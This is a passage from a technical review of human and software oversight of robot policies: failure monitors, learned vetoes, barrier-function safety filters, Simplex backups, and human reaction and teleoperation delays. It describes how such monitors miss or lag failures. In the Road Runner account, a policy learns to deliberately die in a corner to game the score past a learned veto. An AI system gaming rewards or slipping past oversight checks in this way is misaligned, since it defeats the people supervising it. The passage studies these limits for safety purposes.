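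A failure can also be too small for a monitor to detect. When the arm poured coffee beans, the progress monitor scored 0.26, worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a few spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the policy's features. The score is uncertain, though, because each task had only 20 runs and a version of the monitor trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs.

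A more general problem is that a monitor may face conditions it wasn't calibrated for. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, calibrated monitors under one set of conditions and tested them with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a physical robot running the VLA π0, the monitor from *SAFE* scored 0.41. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, but the policy failed so often that predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With another policy, the improved monitor scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure every time.

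Many alarms are correct but late. In the published examples from the physical tests in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. One cause is how the training data is labeled. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that labeling every moment of a failed run as a failure mislabels all the normal motion before the mistake. Their monitor learns where in a run the trouble starts, and its accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best comparable monitor.

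Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, try to catch mistakes before they happen by predicting what the scene will look like after the proposed chunk of actions and scoring that prediction before the robot moves. In failed runs with the policy OpenVLA, their monitor's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through, compared with 64% for the monitor from *SAFE*, counting missed failures as 100%. With π0, the averages were nearly the same (40% for *REAP* and 38% for *SAFE*).

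### How long a failing run can still be rescued

An early alarm is useful only if somebody or something can still save the task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a failing task can still be saved. It used simulation, which made it possible to rewind a failing run and try something else from exactly the same moment. Two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, ran 1,562 episodes of tabletop tasks and failed in 262. The software saved the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then ran 128,340 branches from these saved states.

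Each branch tried one of two responses, either letting the policy continue with small random disturbances to its commands or having a fixed script take over for 20 to 30 steps before the policy resumed. The script froze the arm, lowered and opened the gripper if the last gripper command called for it, and pulled the arm back. Each saved moment got at least four branches per response, and up to 16 if the result was close. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. The last such moment in a run is the run's recoverability horizon.

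OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the tasks with deliberate disturbances. Only 14 of these failures had a saved moment from which the policy could continue and succeed at least 50% of the time. With the script as a second option, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached a 50% success rate from any saved moment.

For the 14 failures, the horizon was typically at step 44 of 220. In runs where these events occurred, that was about 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before it dropped the object. Someone who waited for the drop would usually have been too late to save the task by letting the policy continue. In the failures that were recoverable both ways, the script moved the horizon back by a median of 40 steps, so the time available depends on the response as well as the mistake.

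The script did not always help. For π0.5, each response could rescue 25 of 55 failures. In two tests with deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the script rescued fewer failures than doing nothing. It rescued 43 of 51 in one test, compared with 50 for doing nothing, and 41 of 87 in the other, compared with 51.

When the only response was to let the policy continue, every monitor in the study gave more than half of its alarms after the horizon, among failures that had both. This is partly because the horizon comes very early in most of these runs. Even an alarm at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

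### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Suppose every alarm makes the robot stop, return to the start and try again. This saves time when the attempt would have failed, but a false alarm wastes time by interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out the false-alarm rate at which the time wasted equals the time saved. They counted each reset as one unit and weighted each step so that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a unit.

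Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *c* the cost of a step. A failed attempt lasts *T*_f steps and ends in a reset anyway, so an alarm at step *t*_d saves only the remaining steps. The average saving per attempt is

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)$$

A false alarm at step *t*_fa costs a reset and a whole new attempt, which takes *C* on average until the task is done. Against that, the robot no longer spends the steps it still needed to finish at step *T*_s. If *f* is the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts, the average loss is

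$$(1-p)\,f\,\left[\,1+c\,(t_{fa}-T_s)+C\,\right]$$

Setting the two equal gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1+c\,(t_{fa}-T_s)+C}$$

The table gives the measured values for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while.

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, *p* | 13.72% | 11.43% |
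| Cost of a step in resets, *c* | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| Length of a failed attempt, *T*_f | 220 | 220 |
| Failures caught, *d* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Step of a correct alarm, *t*_d | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Step of a false alarm, *t*_fa | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Step at which those attempts would have succeeded, *T*_s | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per completed task without a monitor, *C* | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, *f*\* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
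| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.159. The numerator is 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87, or 0.079, and the denominator is 1 − 0.056 + 0.297, or 1.241. The result is 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241, or about 1%.

Of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail, and the monitor stops 121 of these early. Each early stop saves 0.09 resets, or 11 in total. The monitor also interrupts 63 of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, and each interruption adds 1.24 resets, or 78 in total. Overall, the monitor adds 67 resets over the 800 tasks that the robot completes, or 0.08 per task.

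A perfect detector would recognise every failure at step 0, so *d* is 1 and *t*_d is 0. Even then, it would save only 220 steps, or 0.23 resets, per failure. False alarms would cancel out these savings if they occurred in 2.8 to 3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when they occurred. This limit falls as robots improve, because there are fewer failures to catch and more successes to interrupt. If OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 1% of attempts, the limit from the same formula would be about 0.2% for a perfect detector.

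None of the real monitors lowered the cost on these two main sets of tasks. One modelled on *SAFE* had a threshold set for 5% false alarms, but the rate on new data was 26.5%. It lowered the cost slightly, though, in three of six tests with the weakened policies, which failed more often. Yet the monitors scored better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. This is partly because every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. Scores for whole runs, such as the progress monitor's 0.909, may be too high wherever failed runs last longer than successful ones.

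The figures of 2.0 to 3.3% apply to simulated tasks in which a failure only wastes time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and each alarm came in time to prevent that damage, the break-even rate for the simple monitor with OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1% to about 11%. The monitor's actual rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable.

The response to an alarm matters just as much. Sending the same alarms to the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor was clearly better than none on the main tasks. A person who gets a false alarm can look at the robot and let it carry on, which takes some attention but doesn't end the attempt. A person might also rescue some of the 32 failures that the script could not fix, or might arrive after the time limit. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested only the script, so their results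 do not show how often human help would be worthwhile.

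## Human limits set in advance and enforced by software

Someone who responds to a robot's alarms has to be available when one sounds, and many alarms come too late. People can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what the robot must not do and having software apply that limit to every command. The software can learn the limit from examples of a person's interventions, or engineers can write it as a formula.

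### A veto learned from a person

A policy that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person prevent the mistakes while policies learned to play three Atari games. At each step, the person saw the screen and the policy's proposed move, and could replace a forbidden move with a safe one before it took effect. The policy received a penalty for each blocked move. The software recorded every situation and move, and whether the person blocked it.

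After about four and a half hours, Saunders and colleagues used these records to train a second network, the Blocker, to predict whether the person would block a move. They set its threshold low, so that it would stop some harmless moves but miss as few forbidden ones as possible. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training. Without any supervision, the policies broke the rules more than 10,000 times in each game. The results with supervision varied:

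- In Pong, the paddle had to stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. It never entered the zone.
- In Space Invaders, the policy was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. It never did.
- In Road Runner, the policy was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. Deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The Blocker had to stay on permanently. When Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking moves and kept only the penalties, the violations never ceased. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting, since a policy that no longer enters the forbidden zone gets no more penalties to learn from. After one policy had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The same Blocker also stopped every forbidden move by other Pong policies, including one whose earlier training had rewarded it for entering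 the zone.

Road Runner was harder because a well-timed death lets the player repeat part of the first level, where a policy can earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for much of the training. After 16 million frames, the policy learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. The Blocker probably missed this because the corner looks unlike the rest of the screen. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training images and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. A learned veto thus reproduces the person's errors, and a policy that is still learning may learn harmful actions that the veto fails to block.

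The labour is a further obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

$$C=t\cdot\rho\cdot N$$

where *t* is the time needed to judge one situation, *N* the number of forbidden moves the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ the number of situations the person sees for each such move. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a forbidden move only about once in 100,000 situations. Collecting 120 examples from such a policy would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the rule would be never to fall off a ledge, the estimate is at least a year, because a policy may need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges.

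These games also made human oversight easier. Saunders and colleagues slowed them down for the human overseer and chose only disasters that a single move could prevent at the last moment. A physical robot cannot always slow down, and the last chance to prevent a failure may come well before the failure is visible.

### Automating the help but not the veto

Later research has reduced the amount of human work. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined demonstrations, interventions and evaluations to train a simulated drone, with the person doing less as the policy improved. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a program to decide when a physical robot arm needs help while it learns by trial and error. This program, the scheduler, repeatedly gives control of the arm to one of three controllers:

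- the policy that is still learning
- trajectory correction, which steers the gripper to a point on the path of a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which estimates where the objects are and runs a suitable sequence of prepared movements

When a controller has finished its turn of *k* steps, the scheduler receives a score:

$$R=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}r_{t+j}-c_{\text{help}}-c_{\text{time}}\min\!\left(\frac{k}{K},1\right)$$

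Here *r* is the reward for progress in the task, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The penalty *c*_help applies only if the scheduler chose one of the two kinds of help, and the last term is a penalty that grows with the length of the turn, up to *K* steps. The scheduler learns from these scores which controller does best in which situation. Reliable help could hide how much the policy has improved, so the system regularly makes the policy work alone, and lengthens these periods when the policy does well.

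The arm learned five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, in 29 to 131 minutes each. It then succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. One of these was HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects the robot throughout training. A person steered the arm for 54.03% of the training steps with HIL-SERL, 14.29% with an automated method called AutoSERL, and 0.77% with UniIntervene++. Software or a person still helped in 56.04% of the steps with UniIntervene++, so the robot did not need less help overall, but the software provided almost all of it. The need for help declined during training. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

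The 0.77% figure covers only steering. Someone still had to be ready to take over, mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could move the arm into unsafe positions. The scheduler's score has no term for danger, so it does not learn what a person would forbid. It coaches the policy as an operator does in HIL-SERL, but the person keeps the veto. The scheduler also relies on material prepared in advance. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy in two tasks, success fell to zero in both.

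### Limits written as a formula

A limit that people can state in measurable quantities needs no examples. A safety filter can check each command against it and change or block the command before the motors receive it. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. To prevent collisions, *h* can be the distance to an obstacle minus the gap that the robot must keep. The filter does not wait for *h* to reach zero but limits how fast it may shrink:

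$$\frac{dh}{dt}\geq-\alpha h$$

The engineer chooses the number α. If *h* starts positive and this condition always holds, *h* never becomes negative. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, which replaces αh with any suitable function that increases with *h* and is zero at the boundary. For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, in every state at least one command must also meet the condition.

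Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a wall at speed *v*. The margin *h* shrinks at that speed, so *dh/dt* is −*v* and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. If α is 2 per second and 0.5 metres of margin remain, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. The filter leaves a command of 0.7 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1. With 0.1 metres left, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. If the policy always commands a speed above the limit, the margin halves every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

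A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 per second, which in this example would allow 5 metres per second at the same distance. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a filter that runs 20 times a second holds each command for 0.05 seconds. At the speed limit, the robot uses up 10% of its remaining margin in each step if α is 2, and half of it if α is 10. If α is above 20, a single step could take the robot past the boundary.

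The robot must also be able to slow down as quickly as the formula requires. To follow the limit in the example, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared when moving at 1 metre per second. With weaker brakes, it could be unable to avoid the wall from a state that the formula classifies as safe. So *h* should account for the robot's brakes and steering as well as the distance, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out for mobile robots.

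In three dimensions, the filter looks for the permitted command *u* that is closest to the policy's own:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u}\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}\geq-\alpha h$$

If a robot arm is moving diagonally towards a glass, the filter reduces the motion towards the glass and leaves the sideways motion alone. In the system Hu and colleagues built, this calculation took 0.36 milliseconds per command, which is fast enough to check every command at 20 a second.

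### Switching to a simple backup

Whereas a filter adjusts the policy's commands, the Simplex design replaces the policy when the robot gets too close to danger. Engineers originally proposed the design as a safe way to test new controllers on critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully trust, a simple one they have verified, and a monitor that switches between them.

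For a delivery robot, the backup might only brake. The monitor calculates where the robot could be a moment from now if the policy stays in control. If the backup could still stop the robot safely from there, the policy keeps control. Otherwise the monitor switches to the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not need the policy's abilities, because it only has to maintain or restore safety. This avoids the difficulty of verifying a large neural network, since the proof concerns the backup and the switch.

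However, the policy can operate only where engineers can prove that the backup works. If they can prove this only for a small range of states, the monitor will interrupt many harmless motions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the range by giving a mobile robot several backups and choosing among them according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot driven by a controller that had learned from demonstrations. They chose this design partly because filters can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between different commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, which passes some information from the backup to the main controller to avoid unnecessary switches.

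A good backup action is harder to find when a robot arm is holding something. If the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil over a child's hand, stopping leaves the pan above the hand, and opening the gripper drops the pan.

### How well filters protect a robot arm

Hu and colleagues tested their filter, AEGIS, on the vision-language-action model π0.5 in simulation. They created a benchmark called SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to existing tabletop tasks, near the target or in the arm's path. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to get in the way. The software uses depth cameras to locate the object and encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and *h* is the distance between the two.

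In 1,600 episodes where the policy controlled the gripper's position but not its angle, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles into its own path. When the policy had full control of the gripper, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%.

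AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something. A filter by Wilkinson and colleagues protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. On the same benchmark, this filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the arm also completed more tasks.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In simulation, an episode counted as a collision if the obstacle shifted more than a millimetre beyond its programmed motion. The filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success hardly changed (62.93% without the filter and 61.38% with it), but the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. In 16 trials on a physical arm with the filter, the arm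 touched the obstacle 3 times and completed the task 11 times. Without the filter, it touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 trials and completed the task in 13.

These filters clearly reduce collisions, but a rate of 27% is far higher than the word "guarantee" implies. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right object and enclosed it completely. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception failures. In Agarwal's tests, a vision-language model also chose the obstacle, and in 6 of 624 episodes it chose the wrong one, so the filter protected an object that was not in danger.

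Outdated obstacle positions weakened the filter more. When the obstacle had moved 25 millimetres from its recorded position, the filter retained 82% of its benefit, but at 50 millimetres it retained only 28%. Better perception would not have prevented every collision. In one set of simulated episodes, the collision rate was 46% without the filter, 22% with it, and still 18% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the protected parts will move.

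### When the filter blocks useful motion

A safety filter's collision record means little without its effect on the task, since a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put an obstacle in the path of a physical arm in every episode while it tried to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. The arm hit the obstacle every time without a filter and never with one, but with the filter the π0.5 policy completed only one task in 20. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy could not resume the task from there.

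Huang and colleagues therefore changed the training data. Every policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, but for some policies, 150 of the 200 followed varied paths. In one version, the person steering the arm took curved or sideways routes even though nothing was in the way. In another, they steered it around an obstacle on different sides. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 20 attempts per cell.

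| Policy and task | No filter (always collided) | Filter | Filter and varied routes | Filter and routes around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

The arm had no collisions in any attempt with the filter on. The filter was still needed after varied training. Without it, the version of π0.5 trained on varied routes avoided collisions in 80% of sponge-task episodes, and in only 50% when the obstacles were unlike those in the training setup.

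Other remedies help less or have their own drawbacks. A filter that only brakes along the planned path keeps the arm in familiar positions, but the arm never gets past an obstacle that stays put. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans a way around the obstacle and back to the original path. On SafeLIBERO, 69.06% of episodes with this method were collision-free, compared with 64.69% for AEGIS. The robot completed the task without a collision in 49.69% of episodes, compared with 47.19% for AEGIS. The second gain amounts to about 8 episodes in 320 and could be due to chance.

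### Limits that are hard to write down

All these filters keep the robot away from an object, a rule that is easy to express as a distance. Many household tasks require contact, though, and distance cannot distinguish a right touch from a wrong one. A filter that stops the gripper from touching a cup also stops it from picking the cup up. *ProbeAct* (2026), a system that sets up forbidden zones where a robot has failed before, turns its filter off while the robot is grasping or carrying something. It creates a permanent zone only after a repeated failure, because a zone for every small error would leave the robot too little room to work. Limits on force would need a different formula and suitable sensors, and a rule such as "do not frighten the dog" has no obvious formula.

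A learned filter can enforce some limits that nobody has written as a formula, as the Blocker did. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user states the limit in words and a trained network enforces it. The filters reduced collisions, but less reliably when they worked from images than when they received the obstacles' exact positions. With images, collision rates remained high in a grasping task and a wiping task. Such a network also brings back the original problem, because engineers can no longer check the limit by reading it.

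### Whose judgement the software enforces

Baum and Laux classify such limits as human oversight on the loop, which is reasonable when people have made the decisions that matter. An engineer who sets a robot's maximum speed near a particular machine determines what the robot will do there, and can test the limit before anyone is at risk. In one respect, this control is more reliable than a human takeover, because it doesn't depend on the engineer being alert at the time.

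People decide less than this with the filters for VLAs. They choose the formula, the gap and the value of α, but a model selects the object the formula applies to. The model in AEGIS selects only the most critical obstacle, so the filter doesn't protect a second one. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave this choice to the policy itself in *Your Model Already Knows*. They found that part of π0.5's internal activity shows which object it is about to approach, and their filter treats everything else as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, the average collision rate was about 27%, compared with about 71% for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. But if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object, so people have no independent check on the policy in this case.

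People also have to decide what happens when no safe command exists. The filter that Park, Zhang and colleagues describe makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's carries out the policy's original command and records the event. Designers make these choices, and set the limits themselves, before the robot meets the situation, and any of them could be wrong in a particular case. For example, a rule that keeps an arm away from a glass will also keep it from catching the glass as it falls. Someone who notices that a limit does not suit the situation has to take over in the usual way, with the usual delay.

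## How long a person takes, and how far the robot gets

A takeover begins when a signal, such as a camera image, reaches the person. The person then has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot. If the person is controlling the robot remotely, the command also has to travel back to it. The robot keeps moving throughout, so each step adds to the distance it covers.

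### From the eye to the hand

The fastest human responses take about a fifth of a second. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 people press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye pattern appeared on a screen. They took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 after subtracting the delays of the monitor and the mouse. Using a finger-tapping test on the same people, Woods and colleagues estimated that noticing the pattern took about 0.13 seconds and pressing the button took most of the rest. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age.

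These people knew what would appear, had a finger on the button and had only one possible response. Someone supervising a robot usually has to choose between several responses. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives 0.45 seconds as the average time a driver needs to decide on an action such as braking or steering after recognising a danger. Nearly all values lie between 0.22 and 0.58 seconds.

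How long a person takes to understand something depends on what it is, so no single time is typical. Most drivers understand brake lights at once, but novices in a study by Rosen and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to judge a preview of a robot arm's motion.

Traffic researchers have often measured the whole response, from the signal to the brake pedal. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) cites a well-known review that puts this time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who fully expect the signal, 1.25 seconds for something common but unexpected, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object moving into their path. Road designers in the United States allow 2.5 seconds, according to *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*, so that slower drivers also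 have time to stop.

Markkula and colleagues doubt that such fixed values describe real emergencies. They analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, and measured urgency by how quickly the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view relative to its size. Drivers typically braked less than a second after the urgency passed a threshold, and even sooner in more urgent situations. People can therefore react quickly once a danger is obvious, but the danger may have started well before that. A robot arm reaching for the wrong cup moves as smoothly as one reaching for the right cup, so a supervisor may have nothing to react to until late in the motion.

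A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a reasonable assumption for someone who is watching and gets surprised, but optimistic for someone who is doing something else.

### Taking over from an automated car

The largest body of evidence on people who have handed over control comes from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured each time from the alert or the critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

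The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. The mean time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. People were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, but a driver in a real emergency has usually had no rehearsal.

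Nearly all of these studies used simulators. A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), also covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. Ordinary drivers may be slower, since the manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road. Averages also hide a long tail of slow responses, as Liang and colleagues point out, so a car that gives every driver the average time would leave many of them with too little.

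Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

The danger also continues after the driver has taken over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed in detail, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these cases they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the car would have taken to hit that vehicle if neither had changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time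 to collision in the five seconds after switch-off was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the automation switched off, so slow drivers were not the main reason. Braking takes time to build up and slow the car, so a measurement that ends when the person touches the pedal leaves out part of the delay.

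### Signals to and from a distant person

A remote supervisor also has to wait for the signal to travel in both directions. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their self-driving vehicles remotely. The table shows the typical latencies from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, with the round-trip totals. Except for Motional's, the totals assume that signals take equally long each way.

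| Company | One way | Both ways |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 200 to 280 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | 380 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 500 ms |

At worst, a signal takes 500 milliseconds one way at May Mobility and 333 milliseconds at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

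The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The evidence for that exact limit is less clear, because in his slides for *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), Neumeier sets a maximum of 250 milliseconds but calls 300 tolerable based on a user study.

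With longer delays, steering a robot directly can become almost impossible. Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020), in *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, had 21 people guide a robot arm by moving their own arm. When the robot responded half a second late or more, nobody could put two foam blocks in a bin within the one-minute limit. Participants tended to move a little, wait for the robot to catch up, and move again. They did much better with an arm that moved slowly but responded without extra delay. How much delay people can handle depends on the task. Rakita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people completed robotic surgery tasks despite a half-second delay.

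Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, say the delay must be less than 50 milliseconds for precise industrial work, but can be up to 300 for surgery and up to 500 for care robots. They argue that modern mobile networks can meet such requirements under good conditions, and that the operator is now the main constraint. In their trial, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire. The round-trip delay was under 20 milliseconds, but performance still varied strongly with experience.

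These steering limits do not apply directly to most robotaxi staff, because the companies do not ask them to prevent collisions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff do not monitor vehicles continuously, but answer specific questions from the vehicle's software, which can reject their advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a missing answer should not affect the safety of the company's trucks. If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In a letter that the senator's office published with Interiano's, Motional similarly says that its vehicle typically stops or drives very slowly while it waits for help.

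In these designs, the vehicle's software has to avoid a child who runs into the road, so a latency of 150 or 250 milliseconds mostly just adds a short wait. Latency can also make advice outdated, for example if a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb since the camera took the picture, so the software has to check the advice against its current sensor data. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. However, Tesla's staff can also drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), and the limits for steering apply to them.

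### How far the robot gets

Suppose a remote person had to stop a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With 0.3 seconds of round-trip delay and 1.5 seconds of reaction time, the car would travel 13.9 × 1.8 = 25 metres before it began to brake. It would then need about 14 more metres to stop if it slowed by 7 metres per second squared. At 16 km/h, the car would travel 8 metres in the same 1.8 seconds.

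For a robot that works near people, engineers can reverse the calculation and work out how fast it may go. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the time until it starts to brake, and *a* the rate at which it slows down. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d=v\,t+\frac{v^{2}}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance it covers before braking. The second follows from the fact that the robot takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and moves at an average of *v*/2 during that time. Solving the equation for *v* gives the highest speed at which the robot can still stop within the distance *d*:

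$$v=\sqrt{a^{2}t^{2}+2ad}-a\,t$$

An example is a robot that is 1 metre from a person standing still and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If a program starts the brakes after 0.1 seconds, the highest speed from which the robot can stop before reaching the person is √(0.04 + 4) − 0.2, or about 1.8 metres per second. If a human supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to start them, the limit is √(9 + 4) − 3, or about 0.6 metres per second, a third as fast. Both limits are lower if the person is walking towards the robot.

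The table applies both calculations to the response times above. The distance for the car excludes braking.

| Response | Time | Car at 50 km/h travels | Speed limit for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program applies the brakes | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 1.8 m/s |
| Person presses a button at an expected signal | 0.21 s | 3 m | 1.6 m/s |
| Driver brakes at an expected signal | 0.7 s | 10 m | 1.0 m/s |
| Driver brakes after a surprise | 1.5 s | 21 m | 0.6 m/s |
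| The same, with 0.3 s of signal delay | 1.8 s | 25 m | 0.5 m/s |
| Average takeover in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 38 m | 0.4 m/s |

If the robot could slow down five times as quickly, the speed limit with the program would double to 3.6 metres per second, but the limit with the human supervisor would rise only from 0.61 to 0.65. With the human supervisor, the robot travels about 90% of the metre before braking begins, so only a faster response or a larger distance would raise that limit much.

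### The cost of waiting for approval

A robot that waits for approval does not travel any distance while the person thinks, but the task takes longer. If each approval covers *m* seconds of motion and takes *w* seconds, the total time grows by a factor of

$$1+\frac{w}{m}$$

If a policy needs approval for every half second of motion and each approval takes 2 seconds, a task takes 1 + 2/0.5 = 5 times as long. A 30-second task then takes two and a half minutes, even though 2 seconds is little time to judge a motion.

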